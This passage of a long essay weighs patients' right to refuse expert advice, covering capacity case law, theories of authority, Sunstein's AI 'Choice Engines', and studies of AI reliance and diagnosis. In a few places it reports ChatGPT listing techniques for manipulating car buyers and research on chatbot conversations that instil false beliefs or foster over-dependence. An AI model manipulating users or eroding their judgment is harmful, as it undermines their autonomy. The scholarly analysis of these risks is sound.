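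If they are right that values sustain much disbelief, better forecasts would not persuade all the doubters. Suppose that 20 of the 95 able patients still disbelieve a nearly perfect doctor out of faith or hope. Then only 20% of the disbelievers lack the ability to decide, instead of 83%, and disbelief is weak evidence of incapacity even when the doctor is almost certainly correct. How quickly greater accuracy weakens the right to refuse therefore depends on why people disbelieve experts, and the reasons may differ between, say, religious patients and frightened ones.

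The distinction between declining to believe and being unable to believe is harder to defend. It assumes that people have some control over their beliefs, and philosophers dispute how much. The authors set that debate aside and assume only that some beliefs are partly voluntary. But if someone offered you a fortune to believe that you were ten feet tall, you could only pretend to. A convinced vaccine sceptic may be just as unable to believe the official advice. If that inability showed incapacity, he might fail the test for capacity, yet the authors rightly say that he can decide whether to have a vaccine.

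They find evidence of choice in the language of the case. Tunnicliffe said that Sudiksha had "closed her mind" to palliative care, and Roberts wrote that she "refuses to contemplate" the prognosis. But Roberts also wrote of her "inability" to accept it. People use both kinds of phrase loosely, and neither shows whether Sudiksha could have believed her doctors if she had tried.

A better question is whether the patient can reason about the forecast without believing it. A doctor could ask, "If we are right and you have only weeks to live, what would you want?" A patient who can answer, with reasons that make sense to her, can weigh the information. Sudiksha partly did this. In passages of the appeal judgment that Dignity in Care reproduces, she says that she would put up with pain for the therapy, and her whole family thinks that any chance is better than none. If she meant that, she would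 have wanted to continue even with a 1% chance, and her mistake about the odds did not affect her choice.

But she also said that she would bear the pain for a treatment she thought had a 50% chance of success. She might have chosen differently if she had thought the chance was 1%, and in that case acting on her mistaken belief would not have served her values. Nobody seems to have established whether she would have. She would not discuss palliative care with Tunnicliffe, and Bagchi did not raise it with her.

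Wellesley and colleagues also point out that Sudiksha's family shared her beliefs. Nobody suggested that her parents and brother lacked capacity, so it would be odd to say that she did. Their shared belief is good evidence that her disbelief did not come from a damaged brain, however accurate her doctors were. But a patient with the same belief and no family at her bedside could not rely on this evidence, although she might be just as capable.

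### How courts have applied the ruling

The main later case concerns *insight*, a clinical term for a patient's awareness of his own condition. The Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), also known as *CT v Lambeth*, describes a man in his fifties who had a head injury as a child and had lived on the streets for years. He was in hospital and at first wanted to return to the streets. Most of the doctors thought he lacked capacity to decide where to live and what care to accept, while social workers thought he had it.

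Five weeks after the Thirumalesh appeal, a judge found that CT lacked capacity because he could not weigh the fact that he had mental impairments. On appeal, Mrs Justice Theis held that this was circular, because people with impairments will almost inevitably fail a test that requires them to recognise their impairment. She quoted the passage about a verifiable medical consensus, told assessors to apply the words of the Act without adding to them, and warned against "pathologising disagreements". She sent the question of whether CT had capacity back to the first judge.

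Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* calls CT's case a companion to Sudiksha's, since neither disbelief nor a lack of insight is now enough on its own for a finding of incapacity. That should prevent some careless findings. But CT was not disputing a forecast that everyone else had good reason to accept, so we cannot tell from his case how much weight a judge would give to disbelief in such a forecast.

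Judges are also still willing to disagree with experts about capacity. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* describes a 2026 case about a 27-year-old autistic woman. The court rejected an experienced psychiatrist's assessment, which no other expert had contradicted, because he had not explored one consequence of her decision, the loss of her placement. Judges' willingness to disagree gives patients some protection against a bad assessment. The case also shows how much can depend on a single consequence, which matters if better forecasting identifies more consequences to consider.

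Having capacity would not have guaranteed Sudiksha the treatment she wanted. Wellesley and colleagues think her doctors could in principle have declined to continue dialysis, but found no clear precedent for withdrawing treatment in this way from a patient with capacity. Patients without capacity now have a clearer safeguard. According to Medical Futility Blog's *UK Hospitals Cannot Unilaterally Withdraw Life-sustaining Treatment on "Clinical Grounds"* (2026), the Court of Appeal held in *Townsend v Epsom & Helier* that unresolved disputes about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from incapacitated adults must go to court, even if the hospital calls the decision a clinical one. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report July 2026 Practice and Procedure* (2026) notes that a further appeal has permission to proceed.

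## Whether knowing better gives a right to command

Courts have mostly dealt with patients who disbelieve their doctors by asking whether the patients have capacity. Suppose a surgeon tells a 62-year-old man who plainly has capacity that a weakened artery in his abdomen may burst, and that he should have an operation to repair it. He understands her, but he feels well and says no. Even if she is right, and the operation would serve him by his own standards, it is not obvious that this gives her any right to his obedience.

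Applbaum (2017), in *The Idea of Legitimate Authority in the Practice of Medicine*, calls physicians *epistemic* authorities, meaning authorities on what to believe. The man cannot read the scan, so his doctor's word gives him a reason to believe that the artery may burst, and indirectly a reason to have the operation. *Normative* authority, by contrast, is the power to change what people owe, or what others may do to them, by giving an instruction. Applbaum compares the doctor to a weather forecaster who tells listeners to carry an umbrella. A listener who leaves it at home may get wet, but he has not wronged the forecaster, and the radio station cannot punish him. Likewise, a patient who ignores good advice breaks no duty to his doctor, even if he stays ill, and she may not force the treatment on him.

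The comparison explains the distinction, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that doctors should have more power than forecasters. Applbaum argues from a general theory that an authority is legitimate only if it is a group that can act as one and counts the people it governs as free members. A board that matches donated organs to patients can govern a transplant surgeon in this way, and its decisions bind her even if she could have designed a better matching system. A surgeon and her patient do not form such a group, however good her judgment is. Applbaum invites readers who reject his theory to substitute their own, and some theories give accuracy a much larger role.

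### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to decide it. He calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In medicine, he says, the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. The fallacy is tempting in politics because most people have never consented to their government, and expertise seems to offer another basis for its authority.

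In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), he explained that the inference needs an extra premise, such as that whoever knows best may make laws and enforce them. But that premise would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, they would decide whether it was. In medicine, the same premise would give anyone who was correct about the artery, including the man's brother-in-law, the right to order the operation.

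This shows that accuracy alone does not confer authority, but leaves open whether accuracy combined with something else could. Estlund says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question is not rhetorical and that some answers to it succeed. He thinks "Because I know best" is not one of them, even from the Pope or his own mother. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "Because I know best", if true, sounds a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

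Accuracy still matters to Estlund. He thinks a jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, but it would not if juries did no better than chance. He also thinks expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Reasonable people include many who are mistaken, but not the crazy or the vicious. An atheist can reasonably doubt that the Pope knows God's will, so the Pope may not rule the atheist, even if the Pope does know it.

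That condition protects people from experts whose expertise can reasonably be doubted, such as Halsted's followers. It protects them less against a *near-infallible adviser*, one that everyone has good grounds to think is almost never wrong, including when people refuse its advice. At some point, doubting such an adviser might stop being reasonable. Estlund could then still ask what makes it boss, but he could no longer object that its expertise is open to reasonable doubt.

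### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the most developed argument that greater accuracy can justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is that people should obey an authority when doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. One condition, as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, is that the authority must base its directives mainly on those reasons. A surgeon who ordered the operation because her trainees needed practice would not meet this condition.

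The central condition, the *normal justification thesis*, is that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on his own reasons by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to work out for himself what those reasons require. The man's reasons include wanting to see his grandchildren grow up, the danger of the operation and his dislike of hospitals. If he would choose correctly on his own in 80 of 100 decisions like this, and the surgeon would in 95, the surgeon meets the condition.

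Raz adds that an authority's directive *pre-empts* the person's own weighing of reasons. The directive replaces the reasons against it, rather than being weighed alongside them, because the authority has already taken those reasons into account. He compares this to a court judgment, which the losing side may not reopen by repeating its arguments. If the surgeon had this kind of authority, the man could not give his dislike of hospitals as a reason to refuse.

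In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, Himma (2007) objects that patients can often benefit from a doctor's knowledge without giving up their own judgment, by giving the advice great weight but still making the decision themselves. He points to people with cancer who check their doctors' advice against the latest research, which a generalist may not have had time to read.

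Whether weighing the advice works better than obeying it depends on how often the adviser is right in disputed cases. If the man overrules the surgeon in six of the 100 decisions, including four of the five in which she is wrong, he corrects four mistakes and makes two. He then gets 97 decisions right, two more than if he had always obeyed. If he overrules her in ten and still catches only four of her mistakes, he makes six of his own and gets 93 right. If all mistakes are equally bad, overruling her gives better results than always obeying only if she is wrong in more than half of the cases in which he overrules her.

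If an adviser errs once in 1,000 decisions, the man could improve on its record only by overruling it exactly once, in the right case. Himma concedes that it may be prudent for someone, however competent, to let an adviser's judgment replace his own if he knows the adviser is sincere and infallible about his interests.

A near-infallible adviser therefore seems to meet the normal justification thesis easily, but Raz's reply to one objection complicates this. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) describes how the philosopher Stephen Darwall challenged Raz with the example of a financial expert whose instructions Darwall would do well to follow when saving for retirement. She seems to meet the thesis's condition, yet she has no right to his obedience. Raz agreed that she has no authority over Darwall but denied that she meets the condition, because once Darwall believes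 her about which fund to choose, he knows what she knows, and she no longer knows better than he does.

On this view, expertise by itself gives authority only over what to believe. Authority over action requires an instruction that does more than report what is already best, as when a legislator settles which side of the road people should drive on. The surgeon's instruction only reports what is best, because the artery is equally dangerous whatever she says. If the man believes her about the artery, she knows nothing more about it that could give her authority over him. She keeps that advantage in knowledge only if he disbelieves her.

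Raz also took the financial expert's advice to be that if Darwall is going to invest in a pension fund, he should choose this one. To tell him to invest at all, the expert would need to know much more about his life. Similarly, the surgeon may know that the operation is the best way to prevent a burst artery, but to know that the man should have it, she must also know how much he minds the risks and the recovery. Few surgeons know their patients that well. An adviser that was nearly infallible about what he should do would have to know how much he minds them.

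### Decisions better made by oneself

If the adviser knows all this and the man doesn't believe it, the case meets the normal justification thesis. Whether the adviser has authority then depends on Raz's *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to "decide for oneself, unaided by authority". Kirby explains that, for Raz, people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships, so it is sometimes better for them to decide for themselves, even if they decide worse.

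Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the condition with a yacht club that bans inflatable slides from its marina. A member who has no interest in slides loses nothing by leaving the decision to the club's board, but the condition might fail for a member who saw it as an important exercise of her autonomy. The man with the weak artery probably doesn't care which stitch the surgeon uses, so he can leave that to her. Whether to have the operation is different, because it means choosing between a risk of dying in surgery now and a risk of dying suddenly later. Ms B's decision about her ventilator was even more clearly hers to make.

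This condition compares the value of choosing for oneself with the value of choosing correctly, so greater accuracy affects it, though perhaps only slightly. The man gets 15 more decisions in 100 right if the surgeon decides than if he decides for himself, and almost 20 more if a near-infallible adviser decides. If deciding for himself was worth more to him than the first gain, the further gain of almost five would change the result only if the comparison was already close. Most of the case for obeying a near-infallible adviser is therefore also a case for obeying a good surgeon today.

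This calculation assumes that both values can be measured on one scale. Raz admits that they may not be, and that this has the "(uncomfortable) result that whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". Someone who thinks survival matters more than choice will say the independence condition is met for all life-saving surgery, while Dax Cowart would have said it was not met for his. They could use the service conception to identify what they disagree about, but not to settle it.

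A near-infallible adviser might try to settle whether this man would do better to decide for himself. Raz thinks there are facts about what people have reason to do, whether or not they believe them, so there may be a fact about this too. The adviser could know it and correctly tell the man that he would not. The independence condition would then not protect him, because it protects people's choices only where choosing for themselves is in fact better for them. This is less protection than the autonomy rationale is supposed to give.

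### Knowing whom to follow

Raz also requires that people be able to find out, with as much inquiry as the matter deserves, that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise they could obey the right person only by luck. The man doesn't have to check the surgeon's results himself, because Raz lets people rely partly on what others tell them.

Placani doubts that people can always know what Raz requires. She argues, among other things, that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act *as if* someone had authority, rather than a reason to believe that she has it. Raz could reply that if having authority just means meeting his conditions, good reason to believe that they are met is good reason to believe in the authority. Placani's complaint that Raz never fully explains "right reason" is harder to answer, because we can't find out whether an adviser is reliable unless we can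 tell when it was right. Judging how many patients had most reason to accept a treatment is harder than counting how many survived. Anyone scoring an adviser's record would have to decide whether treating Cowart against his will was a success, and a claim of 99.9% accuracy would depend on many such decisions.

Patients may also be bad at choosing whom to trust. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it compensates for the other person's shortcomings and obeying does not expose that person to very similar problems. A frightened patient who cannot think clearly about an operation may be no better at telling a careful surgeon from a confident quack. Under a policy of obeying experts, he would then make his mistake when choosing a surgeon instead of when deciding about the operation.

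It is also unclear whether the patient must believe that the adviser is reliable or only be able to find out. Kirby shows that Raz's writings support both readings. Raz says that people who follow an authority remain self-reliant because they use their own judgment to recognise it, which suggests that they must believe it is reliable. But he also says that governments have authority over Nazis and religious extremists who reject it. Kirby concludes that Raz cannot hold both views.

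Whether an adviser's authority depends on the patient believing it is reliable makes a large difference to patients. If it does, a patient who doubts the adviser's reliability is not under its authority. A patient who trusts the adviser will believe what it tells him, so by Raz's reply to Darwall he is not under its authority either. An adviser whose only qualification is knowing better would then have authority over no one. If belief is not required, the adviser could have authority over exactly those patients who could have found out it was reliable but disbelieved it anyway.

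### A duty to follow and a permission to enforce

Even if the man had a duty to follow the surgeon's advice, that would not give her the right to operate on him against his will. Estlund separates *authority*, the moral power to create duties by giving commands, from *legitimacy*, the moral permission to issue commands and enforce them. He argues that people cannot always escape a duty by refusing to accept it. If you have helped a neighbour a great deal and now need help cleaning your garage, it may be wrong of him to refuse to work under your direction. Estlund thinks he may then have a duty to do what you ask, even though he never agreed to, but it would still be wrong for you to force him.

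Suppose the man with the weak artery is bringing up three children alone. He may owe it to them to have the operation, and his sister could fairly tell him so. On Estlund's account, a wrongful refusal can leave a person with a duty, but it does not give others the use of his property or his body. If someone wrongly refuses to lend you his car, you still may not take it, and Estlund says that people may not touch you without your consent. Surgery is far more invasive than touching, so the father's refusal stands even if it is wrong.

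Himma argues that even infallibility would not give an adviser a right to enforce its directives. He imagines someone who always knows what morality requires and never commands anything else. People ought to do what this person commands, but only because they already had a duty to do it, so disobeying the command is not a further wrong. Even when someone has a duty, not just anyone may enforce it. If a neighbour's child steals from you, she has wronged you, but punishing her is normally up to her parents. The surgeon's claim is weaker still if the man has no dependants, because his refusal may not break any moral duty.

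Himma imagines a country, Coercia, whose laws require exactly what people have most reason to do, but whose officials despise the citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them. If Raz's thesis were enough to make a government legitimate, this government would be legitimate. The example is less useful because the racism alone could explain why we condemn Coercia. Himma's point about punishment is stronger. The thesis does not rule out executing people who park in front of fire hydrants, because a government can know where people should park without knowing how severely to punish those who park elsewhere. Raz could accept this and say that his thesis explains only when people have a duty to obey. But then anyone using the thesis to justify overriding a refusal would need a further argument about enforcement.

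Applbaum thinks enforcement can be legitimate even where there is no duty to obey. A doctor who disagrees with a rule of her professional association may have no moral obligation to follow it, but she may still have no right to complain if the association disciplines her. Himma, by contrast, holds that coercion is permissible only against someone who has culpably broken an obligation. That seems too strict, since a hospital may isolate a patient with infectious tuberculosis who has done nothing wrong.

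The hospital needs to claim only that isolating the patient prevents serious harm, not that it has a right to his obedience. Someone who drags a stranger out of the path of a bus claims no authority over the stranger either. A surgeon who wanted to operate on the man despite his refusal could likewise deny having any authority over him and argue only that the operation will do him far more good than harm by his own standards. Estlund writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing better is "incapable of justifying your coercing me to obey", but this surgeon would be appealing to the benefit to the man, not to a right to be obeyed.

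Her comparison with the bus is imperfect because the stranger had no time to refuse and would almost certainly have wanted help, whereas the man has heard her advice and said no. If his refusal makes the difference, he must have a claim over his own body that a benefit to him does not override. Estlund assumes such a claim when he says that nobody may touch you without your consent, but pointing out the expert/boss fallacy does not establish it.

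## AI that knows the chooser's interests: Cass Sunstein's Choice Engines

Few surgeons know how much a patient minds the pain and risk of an operation. Since 2024 the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, has argued that AI could give people advice that accounts for their preferences. He writes mostly about cars and pensions rather than surgery.

Sunstein calls such a system a *Choice Engine*. People tell it about themselves and what they want, and it recommends one or more options. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that these systems could save people money and time, and protect their health, by making up for missing information and common errors of judgment. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) adds that the law might authorise or even require Choice Engines, and that they could take account of harm to other people, such as the pollution from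 a car. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) draws on Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek to present them as serving the liberal values of autonomy and dignity.

Sunstein wants personal advice because general advice often influences the wrong people. The 2024 manuscript of *Brave New World?* describes evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people without it, who may only feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A system that could identify who needed help could leave everyone else alone.

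### Choosing a car

In one of Sunstein's examples, a fuel-efficient car costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Some buyers may still choose the car with the lower sticker price because of *present bias*, a tendency to give the future too little weight. Sunstein cites Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated that car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents extra to save a dollar in future fuel costs.

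Even these buyers would choose the efficient car in Sunstein's example. At the study's discount rate of 4%, savings of $800 a year for ten years are worth about $6,500 today, and the buyers would pay roughly $1,000 to $2,500 for them. But if the efficient car cost $3,000 more than the other car, they would turn it down and end up about $3,500 worse off in today's money.

A woman about to make this mistake could consult a Choice Engine. It would ask how far she drives and what she likes in a car, add up the running costs, and show her options labelled Good, Better and Best. If she rejected the best one, a moderately paternalistic engine might show her the costs again, ask whether she was sure and make her click several times. A highly paternalistic engine might block the purchase, which would override her refusal. Sunstein describes both kinds but recommends engines that leave the final choice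 to her.

Whether she is making a mistake depends on why she refuses. She may be ignoring the future, or she may dislike hybrids or plan to give up driving next year. Sunstein admits that the evidence on car buyers is mixed. Some studies find that people choose different cars when petrol prices change, which suggests that they already take fuel costs into account. To be right in disputed cases, a Choice Engine has to tell whether a refusal comes from a bias or a preference.

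### How the proposal answers Mill

A Choice Engine with years of a woman's mileage and spending records could base its advice on much more than the general presumptions that Mill distrusted. It might predict better than she can which car she will be glad to own in five years. Brendan McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, describes Sunstein's argument in his 2026 reply, *Brave New Nudge*: if people should choose for themselves because they know best, and an AI system knows better, there is less reason to leave them alone.

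This is a good answer to Mill's argument from knowledge, but it does not address his point that people care more than anyone else about how their own lives go. The company running the engine may care more about selling cars. If the engine does know better, the woman has a reason to listen to it. Mill never objected to advising people or trying to persuade them, only to forcing them.

In the manuscript, Sunstein calls freedom of choice "only a presumption" and says that serious enough harm to people's future selves might justify overriding it. Sunstein's main reason for keeping an opt-out is that people care about different things. This is a form of the fallibility rationale, because whoever makes a rule for everyone cannot know what each person wants. But a Choice Engine is supposed to find out what each person wants, and the better it does so, the weaker this reason for the opt-out becomes.

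*Liberal AI* gives the opt-out a firmer basis by appealing to autonomy and dignity, which do not depend on who knows best. Yet Sunstein also emphasises the "epistemic foundations" of freedom of choice, meaning Mill's and Hayek's arguments about what people know. Both kinds of argument support an opt-out while the engine is often wrong, but only the appeal to autonomy and dignity would still support one if the engine were almost never wrong. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) distinguishes supporters of nudges from coercive paternalists, who already think that findings about human error greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans.

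Sunstein also names several risks. A Choice Engine might be crude, using little more than people's age and income. It might be biased, and there is evidence that language models share some human biases. Its makers might want to exploit people rather than help them. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT how to manipulate people into buying an expensive car. Its answer listed ten techniques, such as quoting the monthly payment instead of the price and adding an unattractive, slightly more expensive model to make the intended car look like good value.

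Sunstein wants to adapt consumer protection law to Choice Engines, for example by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than another option in every respect. An opt-out protects people less against manipulation than these rules would, because a person has to suspect that the advice is bad before she thinks of rejecting it.

### McCord's reply

McCord thinks the greatest danger is a Choice Engine that works well. The woman who accepts its recommendation may get a better car, but she hasn't had to weigh price against comfort or work out what she wants. Doing this once hardly matters. If she does it with every important choice for ten years, McCord argues, she can still opt out but no longer has the judgment to do it well. He bases this on Mill's claim that mental powers, like muscles, weaken without use. He also thinks the process reinforces itself, because the more the engine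 outperforms her, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice she gets.

He also objects that Sunstein's engines have to classify each of a person's wishes as a preference or a bias, because they steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. If an engine treats the woman's liking for fast cars as a bias, its advice may gradually change her tastes until she wants whatever it recommends. To her this would feel like getting wiser. So even if every customer were satisfied, that would not show that the engine had served the wishes they started with.

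Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, has a similar worry about what he calls "autocomplete for life" and would rather build AI that helps people think by asking them questions. He also mentions a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work, after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies. If that is right, both Sunstein's hopes for nudges and his critics' fears are exaggerated, though an AI system that knows someone well may influence her far more than a label does.

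Sunstein has an answer to the charge that relying on AI means giving up autonomy. According to *Second-order agency*, the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's summary of his Oxford seminar, many people want to decide when to make their own choices and when to leave them to someone else. A father who lets a Choice Engine pick his pension so that he can spend more time choosing his daughter's school is using his own judgment about which decision deserves his time. This answers McCord when people deliberately hand over some decisions, but not when they gradually hand over nearly all of them without meaning to.

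Even if McCord is right about the loss of judgment, opting out can still be meaningful. Under the autonomy rationale, an adult may refuse advice even when she judges badly, so she keeps that right when she is out of practice. In law, she would lose it only if she lost capacity.

The fallibility rationale would be weakened more. In the invented example from the beginning, the adviser was right in only 75% of disputed cases because people tended to refuse its bad advice. If reliance on the adviser dulled their judgment until they refused good and bad advice equally often, that figure would rise to 99%, even though the adviser had not improved. A government that cited the 99% to justify overriding refusals would be relying partly on the damage the adviser had done to people's judgment.

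### Whether reliance weakens judgment

McCord cites *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT and others with only their books and notes. McCord reports that the students with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. He does not mention another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers. These students did even better on the practice problems, and did about as well on the exam as those who used only books. The harm therefore depended on the chatbot's design, which supports Koralus's suggestion. The experiment also concerned students learning new material, whereas McCord worries about adults losing judgment they already have.

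In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

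Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, 50 to 100 or more times in a conversation, and appeared to send what Claude wrote. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

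The higher approval supports McCord's claim that this kind of dependence can feel like help. It also suggests that training models to please users might make the problem worse. But the study mainly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgment declined over the years. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill does not always mean losing control over one's life. Someone who can navigate by satellite but not by the stars can still go where she wants. McCord's argument therefore holds only if people lose the ability to judge what matters to them, not just the ability to compare cars.

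*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether people would still catch an adviser's mistakes. In five experiments, 3,132 participants could answer or decline to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a mistake.

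In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The table shows how both groups in that experiment did.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
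|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Having money at stake made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but they still hardly ever declined. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and when no money was at stake, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

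These results show that confident advice can remove doubts that people would otherwise have had, even when the doubts were justified. Each participant took part only briefly and might have been as cautious as ever the next day, so the results do not show that judgment deteriorates. The questions were also trivial and unusually hard for the model. Marcoccia and colleagues tried several more advanced models, and all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others, so accepting their advice would usually have been sensible. McCord's prediction is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet followed people through the decade of reliance he imagines.

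### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Other experiments have measured how much people value making their own decisions. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Participants would have maximized their expected winnings, given their own beliefs about who would be right, by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

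Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, asked participants on what terms they would let someone else make a decision for them. The researchers then turned the likely payoffs from keeping and giving up the decision into two gambles that involved no decision. Participants valued the gamble that matched giving up control about 17% more on average, though they should have valued the two equally if they had cared only about money. This means they had demanded extra payment to give up control.

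In a third study, *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found that people kept control more often than was good for their earnings, whether they stood to gain or lose money. Overconfidence did not explain this, and participants seemed to know that keeping control was costing them money.

An adviser can count a person's enjoyment of choosing as a benefit, but that enjoyment does not give her a right to choose. If a woman values picking her own car at $300 and the wrong car costs her $3,500, then counting benefits alone, she would be better off if someone picked it for her. Her claim to decide would also depend on how much she enjoyed deciding, and some people find it a burden. No one thinks Ms B had the right to refuse her ventilator only because she liked making decisions. In the experiment by Bartling and his colleagues, the decision also affected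 the other person's earnings, so some participants may have been paying for power over someone else, which they had no right to.

The experiments help answer the claim that people care only about outcomes. Rights often protect things that most people care about, and control over one's own decisions appears to be one of them. But justifying a right requires explaining why even someone who would pay nothing for that control should have it, and measuring people's preferences cannot explain that.

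### What developers tell their models to do

The main AI companies have already had to decide how a model should respond when a user rejects good advice. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and behaviour it wants, and calls this document the final authority on the subject. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic tells Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Under the January 2026 text, Claude may voice concerns about a user's decision but should respect their right to decide matters within their own life. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

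OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the five values that now organise the document. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That goes further than an opt-out, because a model could leave every option open without strengthening anyone's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found little change in philosophy or practice. Under the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, models were to give users the information they need to make their own informed decisions, and to follow instructions except in certain harmful categories, such as requests for help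 with self-harm.

A model that refuses such a request does not override anyone in the sense used here. Like the surgeons who would not operate on Rose Kushner's terms, it withholds its help but does nothing to the user against her will. But if most people depended on a few AI systems to book appointments, order medicines or move money, a refusal by all of them could be as hard to get around as nineteen reluctant surgeons were for Kushner.

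These rules favour the user's choice, but they are company policies that the companies can change. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct how those models behave, within limits it sets. A patient who gets advice through an insurer's app built on OpenAI's models is therefore relying on both companies to let her refuse it, and the insurer may have a financial stake in what she decides.

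## Medical AI in 2026 and the proposed right to refuse it

Medical AI systems now diagnose hard cases more accurately than most of the doctors they have been tested against, but they still get many of those cases wrong. In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison between two experienced physicians and o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. The physicians and the model suggested diagnoses for 76 patients at a Boston emergency department, using the electronic records available at triage, when a patient has just arrived, and at two later points. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the model.

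*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that at triage o1 was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the better of two physicians in 55.3%. Human Progress's *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* quotes a news report in *Science* that put the two physicians at roughly 50 to 55%. The gap between o1 and the better physician is nine patients, and the sample is small enough that o1's true rate could easily be anywhere from 56 to 77%.

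Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 79 patients, that the model's lead shrank as more information came in. By the time of admission, o1 was right or nearly right in 80% of cases and the physicians in 76% and 68%. The researchers also tested o1-preview, a slightly older model, on written cases. It scored 86% on questions about managing a patient's care, while doctors using ordinary reference works had scored 34% on the same cases in a previous study. But it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss.

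Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one of the emergency patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and improved before getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model correctly linked the decline to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. It also had only text, whereas a doctor can look at the patient. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, adds that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgently to treat people and where to send them, which may not require an exact diagnosis. She also notes that newer models have overtaken o1.

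One of those newer models, GPT-5, powers Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. In this system, several AI agents question one another's conclusions, ask for more information and order tests before they settle on a diagnosis. *Science* published Microsoft's study of it on 22 October 2026. The researchers had turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions into simulations that reveal the facts step by step. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors, and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8%.

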